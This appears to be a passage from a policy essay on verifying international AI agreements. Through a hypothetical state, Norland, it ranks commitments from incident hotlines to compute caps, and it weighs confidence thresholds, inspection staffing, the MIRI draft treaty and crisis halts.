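An unchecked pledge can do harm if people act on it. Suppose the rival's promise raises Norland's confidence from 60% to 80% without giving it any new evidence. Norland crosses its 75% bar and holds back. If the true chance of compliance is still 60%, it should expect to lose 0.6 units:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

A weak check can mislead in the same way. If officials believe that a check catches 90% of breaches when it really catches 30%, they will be 93% confident of compliance after it finds nothing, when they should be 67% confident. On average they would lose about 0.3 units by holding back. The parties to an agreement should therefore publish what their checks can miss as well as what they find.

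Mowshowitz thinks something similar is happening with company pledges. He welcomed the promise to give evaluators the same access as employees, but finds that the access so far falls short. He also accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeping another as its real policy. Readers of the legal document might then think it describes the company's plans more fully than it does. Karpf questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is preparing to go public.

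Norland should still accept a promise from its rival as a statement of intent, but it should not rely on that promise for anything it couldn't bear to lose.

### Demands that nobody can meet

The opposite danger is that a government asks for verification because it doesn't want an agreement. It can keep raising its demands while making each one sound reasonable by itself. If Norland's minister first estimates the loss from being cheated at 3 units, she needs 75% confidence. When engineers produce a check that gives her 93%, she can raise her estimate to 20 units and ask for 95%. A second strong check, if independent, would bring her to about 99%, but she could then raise her estimate to 200 units.

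Asking for stronger evidence isn't always dishonest, because the stakes may grow as AI improves. The minister's colleagues could test her sincerity by asking her to state in advance what evidence would satisfy her and what Norland would do once it had that evidence. They could also ask whether Norland would accept the same inspections and pay its share of the research. If she wants an agreement, she should find these questions easy to answer. She probably wants to avoid a commitment if she refuses to fund verification tools while complaining that they don't exist.

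Dong describes how this kind of suspicion builds between the two governments. In Dong's account, American terms such as "frontier threshold" have also become tools of industrial policy, because they help decide who may buy and sell advanced AI. When the same words describe a real danger and justify shutting out a competitor, it is hard to tell one purpose from the other. If one government alone drafts a demand for inspections, the other will regard it with the same suspicion.

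Insisting on full verification first also means, in effect, accepting several years without limits. If it took five years to make rules about computing verifiable, as Harack and colleagues suggest, threefold yearly progress in algorithms would cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about 240. A cap written today would then be nearly worthless by the time anyone could check it. A government might still be right to wait if being cheated would be disastrous, but it should count the years without limits as a disadvantage of waiting.

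Norland's foreign minister might suggest a trial. Both countries would observe the cap for six months, and it would lapse unless each had admitted inspectors by then. A shorter promise needs less confidence only if it reduces the harm from cheating by a larger proportion than the benefit of mutual restraint. Six months is a quarter of the two years, so the benefit falls from 1 to 0.25. If the harm also fell by three quarters, from 3 to 0.75, Norland would still need 75% confidence. But a rival that started cheating would need time to prepare a run and train a model, so most of the harm would probably come later. If six months of cheating did only 0.25 units of harm, Norland would need 50%, and the defence minister, who is 60% confident, could agree to the trial.

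## Which AI commitments could come first

The foreign minister's six-month trial would begin with the cap, the promise that would hurt Norland most if its rival cheated. The two governments could instead begin with promises that would do less harm if broken. Under the confidence model, Norland needs less assurance when a breach would do it little harm compared with the promise's benefit, so a weak check may be enough for an early step. The table ranks six commitments by that harm. Its deadlines and thresholds are examples.

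| Commitment | Norland's loss if the rival cheats | Evidence, and whether it exists today | What a breach looks like | What to show before going further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel: report serious AI incidents within 24 hours | A warning it would not have had anyway | Test calls, available now; reports depend on what companies tell their government | An unanswered call, or an incident that officials knew about and hid | Months of answered calls, a joint exercise, and reporting laws in both countries |
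| Shared definitions and a list of sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents | Locations that the rival mostly knows already | Satellite images and permits, available now for most sites this large | A large site missing from the list | Lists that match what each side had found by itself |
| 60 days' notice of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Its own timetable, with nothing in return | Partial: activity at listed sites, and models released later | A large run that comes to light without a notice | Several notices that fit the site and the finished model |
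| Trial inspections and a joint test of meters | Some commercial and military secrets | Visits are possible now; meters are at the prototype stage | Refused entry, removed chips or a rigged test | Error rates that both sides accept, measured at working sites |
| Large runs only at monitored sites and under agreed conditions | Months of delay that the rival avoids | Partial: resident inspectors and records now, proven instruments later | A run elsewhere, or a skipped safety test | Alarms resolved within days, and few chips unaccounted for |
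| A cap or halt | Possibly its whole lead | All of the above, plus a search for hidden sites; good for very large sites and poor for small ones | Any run above the limit | For each renewal, a new search and a revised limit |

### The channel, the lists and the notices

If the rival hides an accident, Norland is no worse informed than before the channel existed, unless it has stopped looking for accidents itself. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) similarly argues that the US-Chinese channel would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power between the two countries.

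Officials can test the line by calling at random hours. Twelve answered monthly calls would be weak evidence of reliability, because a line that failed on one call in five would still have a 7% chance of passing. If officials called weekly for a year, a line that failed on one call in twenty would have the same chance of passing.

A working communication line is of little use if officials have nothing to report. In the United States, bills that would require developers to report incidents have stalled in Congress, according to Delo. Chinese officials have more direct access. Delo reports that two agencies sent representatives to the country's laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Each government could set its own reporting rules without waiting for the other.

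Agreeing on definitions requires parties to give up almost nothing, and it prevents later disputes about measurement. For example, chips can do arithmetic in 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as in 16-bit numbers, so a developer might claim that two 8-bit operations count as one. MIRI's draft treaty would prevent this by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

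Norland can test the rival's list of large sites against its own intelligence. Suppose its analysts have secretly found 30 of the rival's large sites. If the rival left 10% of its large sites off the list, the chance that all 30 would appear on it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A complete match would be good evidence that the rival hadn't left off that many, though somewhat weaker than the 4% figure suggests, because a cheating state would leave off the sites it had hidden best, which Norland's analysts are the least likely to have found.

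New chips should be an exception to the table's order. The two governments should start recording the chips' serial numbers along with the first lists, even if a cap is years away, because a chip that leaves the factory unrecorded may never be found.

Notices are harder to check than lists because satellites don't show what a site is computing. Once a company releases a model, outsiders can estimate how much computing went into it and compare the estimate with the notice. But public data support confident estimates for only some models, and outsiders couldn't make this comparison for a model the company keeps for its own use.

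### A trial visit and a joint test

For a first visit, each government could pick one site from the other's list, preferably one that does ordinary commercial work. The joint test would follow the example of the 1988 nuclear experiment. Engineers from both countries would attach the same meter to a site in each country, run some training jobs openly and hide others, and compare the readings.

To show with 95% confidence that a meter catches at least 90% of hidden runs, the engineers would have to hide 29 runs, and the meter would have to catch them all. Showing that it raises no more than one false alarm per site every 1,000 days would take about 3,000 site-days without a false alarm, for example 100 days at 30 sites. A test at two sites could therefore show that the meter catches hidden runs, but not that its false alarms are rare enough for officials to accept.

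Each side should also let its best engineers try to defeat the meter, since a state that planned to cheat would do the same. Shih and colleagues see their work on jointly trusted research as preparation for more capable systems, which may need more ambitious arrangements. A joint test would suit that purpose because neither government has to accept limits to take part.

### Conditions and limits

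The next commitment would let large training runs go ahead under agreed conditions. A developer might have to train at a monitored site, guard the weights and pass a safety test before increasing the size of the run. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the law and policy forum Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue for broadly similar constraints on both development and deployment, which others can verify and independently audit.

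Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* claims that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, whether restraint is rational depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the winner of a race would gain. Audits are most useful if restraint is rational for both countries, because the two governments would then want the same outcome and mainly need reassurance that the other isn't cheating. But audits cover only declared sites, so the governments would still have to search for hidden chips.

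The Institute for Progress's conditional plan would steer companies away from research above a danger threshold, but would still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today. Companies could move the chips freed from that research to safety work and to serving customers, and inspectors could count the chips moved to serving customers.

A cap carries the largest potential loss if the other side cheats. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely and learn from American work. If the United States stopped advancing while China cheated, China would soon run out of American advances to copy, so catching up would probably take longer than six or seven months. If inspectors found the breach within two months, most of the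 American lead would remain, but if they took a year, it might not.

No government has said how large a lead would make it comfortable with slowing down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington, and none had a clear answer. A government that always wants a larger lead first will never reach the last row of the table. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China, for its part, won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A cap that freezes both countries where they stand would keep it there.

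Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of a group that studied a global pause, proposes enforcing a halt by ending production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run approved models, in some cases with the model's weights built into the circuits. The group thinks the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The pause would do little at first, because existing chips would still work until their owners replaced them.

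### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's researchers published in November 2025, contains a draft treaty that combines nearly all of these commitments. The United States and China would lead a coalition through a council in which each has a veto, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. The main terms are:

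- No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of a model that predates the agreement may not exceed 10²³.
- Before a run above 10²² FLOP, a state must show the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Such runs may use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities.
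- Within 120 days, each state must register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it under monitoring. It must update the register at least every 90 days.
- A state must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and may destroy broken ones only under supervision.

These limits are very low by current standards. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, Norland's site with 16,000 H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in about 26 minutes and reach the banned level in less than two days. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve most of the serious experiments there. Even three ordinary servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would count as a cluster that the state has to register.

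Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because so few could do little harm alone. They estimate that 16 H100s using fast 8-bit arithmetic would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They also want restrictions on research, since better algorithms could make even small clusters dangerous. Progress can come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, a single change in model design, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If something similar happened under the treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limits for thirty days, but the council would have to agree to keep them lower after that.

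The draft builds in verification from the start, but its ban would take effect up to 120 days before the register was complete, so nobody could fully check the pledge at first. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could carry out four forbidden runs in that time. Scher and colleagues mention a faster schedule for the biggest sites, in which states would declare those above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They warn that staging would give states more chances to hide chips.

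They also describe a slower route to the whole agreement, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The first steps would be much like those in the table, but the final limit is a hundred times stricter than Norland's cap.

### Paying for the tools first

In its August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress recommends that the United States start work on verification before any of these commitments. The main US testing centre and industry would lead a consortium to build verification tools, with test sites, prize competitions and one data centre designed so that outsiders can verify everything it does. The defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund further research. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without anyone's permission.

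The institute also wants the testing centre to have at least $84 million a year, compared with the $15 million that Delo reports. Even $84 million is less than the estimated $140 million cost of a single run at Norland's cap, so the expense is not a strong reason to delay.

But the tools alone wouldn't restrain anybody. The same report also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines to extend the American lead, so a Chinese official might suspect that a meter from this programme was meant to do the same. Joint design would help, and the verifiable data centre could host the joint test if Chinese engineers were allowed to examine it.

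### The objection from speed

Governments may not have time for six steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours gradual progress but accepts that building its proposed institutions may take years or decades. The Institute for Progress cites estimates by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. If each of the first five steps took a year, governments following the sequence would not agree a cap until the end of 2031. Even at six months a step, they would not agree one until 2029.

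Those estimates come from companies that benefit from sounding close to success, and the evidence is mixed. METR's simple forecast, which the institute also cites, is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In August, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in general capabilities. The institute adds that full automation might only keep progress at its present rate. Nobody knows whether a gradual plan has two years or ten, so it would be risky to rely on one that needs ten.

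The order of commitments applies to what each government gives up, so engineers and inspectors don't have to wait for it. Suppose definitions and lists take four months, arrangements for notices six, training inspectors nine and testing meters fifteen. The work would take 34 months in sequence, but 15 if it all started together. A government that wanted an agreement after that would find the slow steps already done.

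Norland can do much of this without its rival's consent. It can train inspectors at its own data centres, have its engineers attack its own meters, and pass a law that makes companies report incidents. Security built into the chips would take longest. Scher and colleagues rely on earlier estimates that features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. They think owners could then upgrade existing chips in one or two years, if someone had kept track of the chips. A government that wants such features by 2030 should be funding them now.

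Preparation doesn't make either government willing to stop, and the rival must still agree that a meter is trustworthy. If AI advanced sharply within a few months, the remaining choices would be to slow down alone or make a hurried agreement. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down somewhat alone without losing its lead, partly because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. That would gain some time, but it would not restrain a Chinese project that no longer depended on American work.

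### An agreement made in a crisis

Some people expect no serious agreement until after a disaster. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira interviews Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government. They expect a deadly accident to push Trump and Xi into direct talks. Jeremie Harris gives the example of a month-long blackout that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He thinks a treaty is unrealistic because the Senate would have to ratify it, and says the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist yet.

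A short halt at the largest sites could rely on simpler evidence than a long or complete halt. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably know where the large data centres are, and that governments could locate any others of that size in days or weeks. Inspectors could then visit and confirm that the chips were off, which is much easier than determining whether a running chip is training a model or serving customers.

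Technicians could unplug the fast cables between racks while inspectors watched. Each rack could still run many existing models for hospitals, banks and other customers, who would lose service if everything were switched off. But it would be hard to train a new model across thousands of chips.

The two governments would need to have inspectors trained in advance. Keeping two inspectors on duty day and night at 40 sites takes about 336 staff working 40 hours a week, more than three times as many inspectors as the chemical weapons organisation has. Nobody could recruit and train that many in the week after a disaster. Nor could the governments set up the other basics in that time, such as agreed definitions, a current list of sites and a staffed telephone line.

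A short halt also limits how much computing hidden sites can do. In 90 days, 10,000 undeclared H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of Norland's cap. A crisis agreement could therefore start with a 90-day halt and require stronger evidence for each extension, such as access to chip factories' records for the first and challenge inspections for the second.
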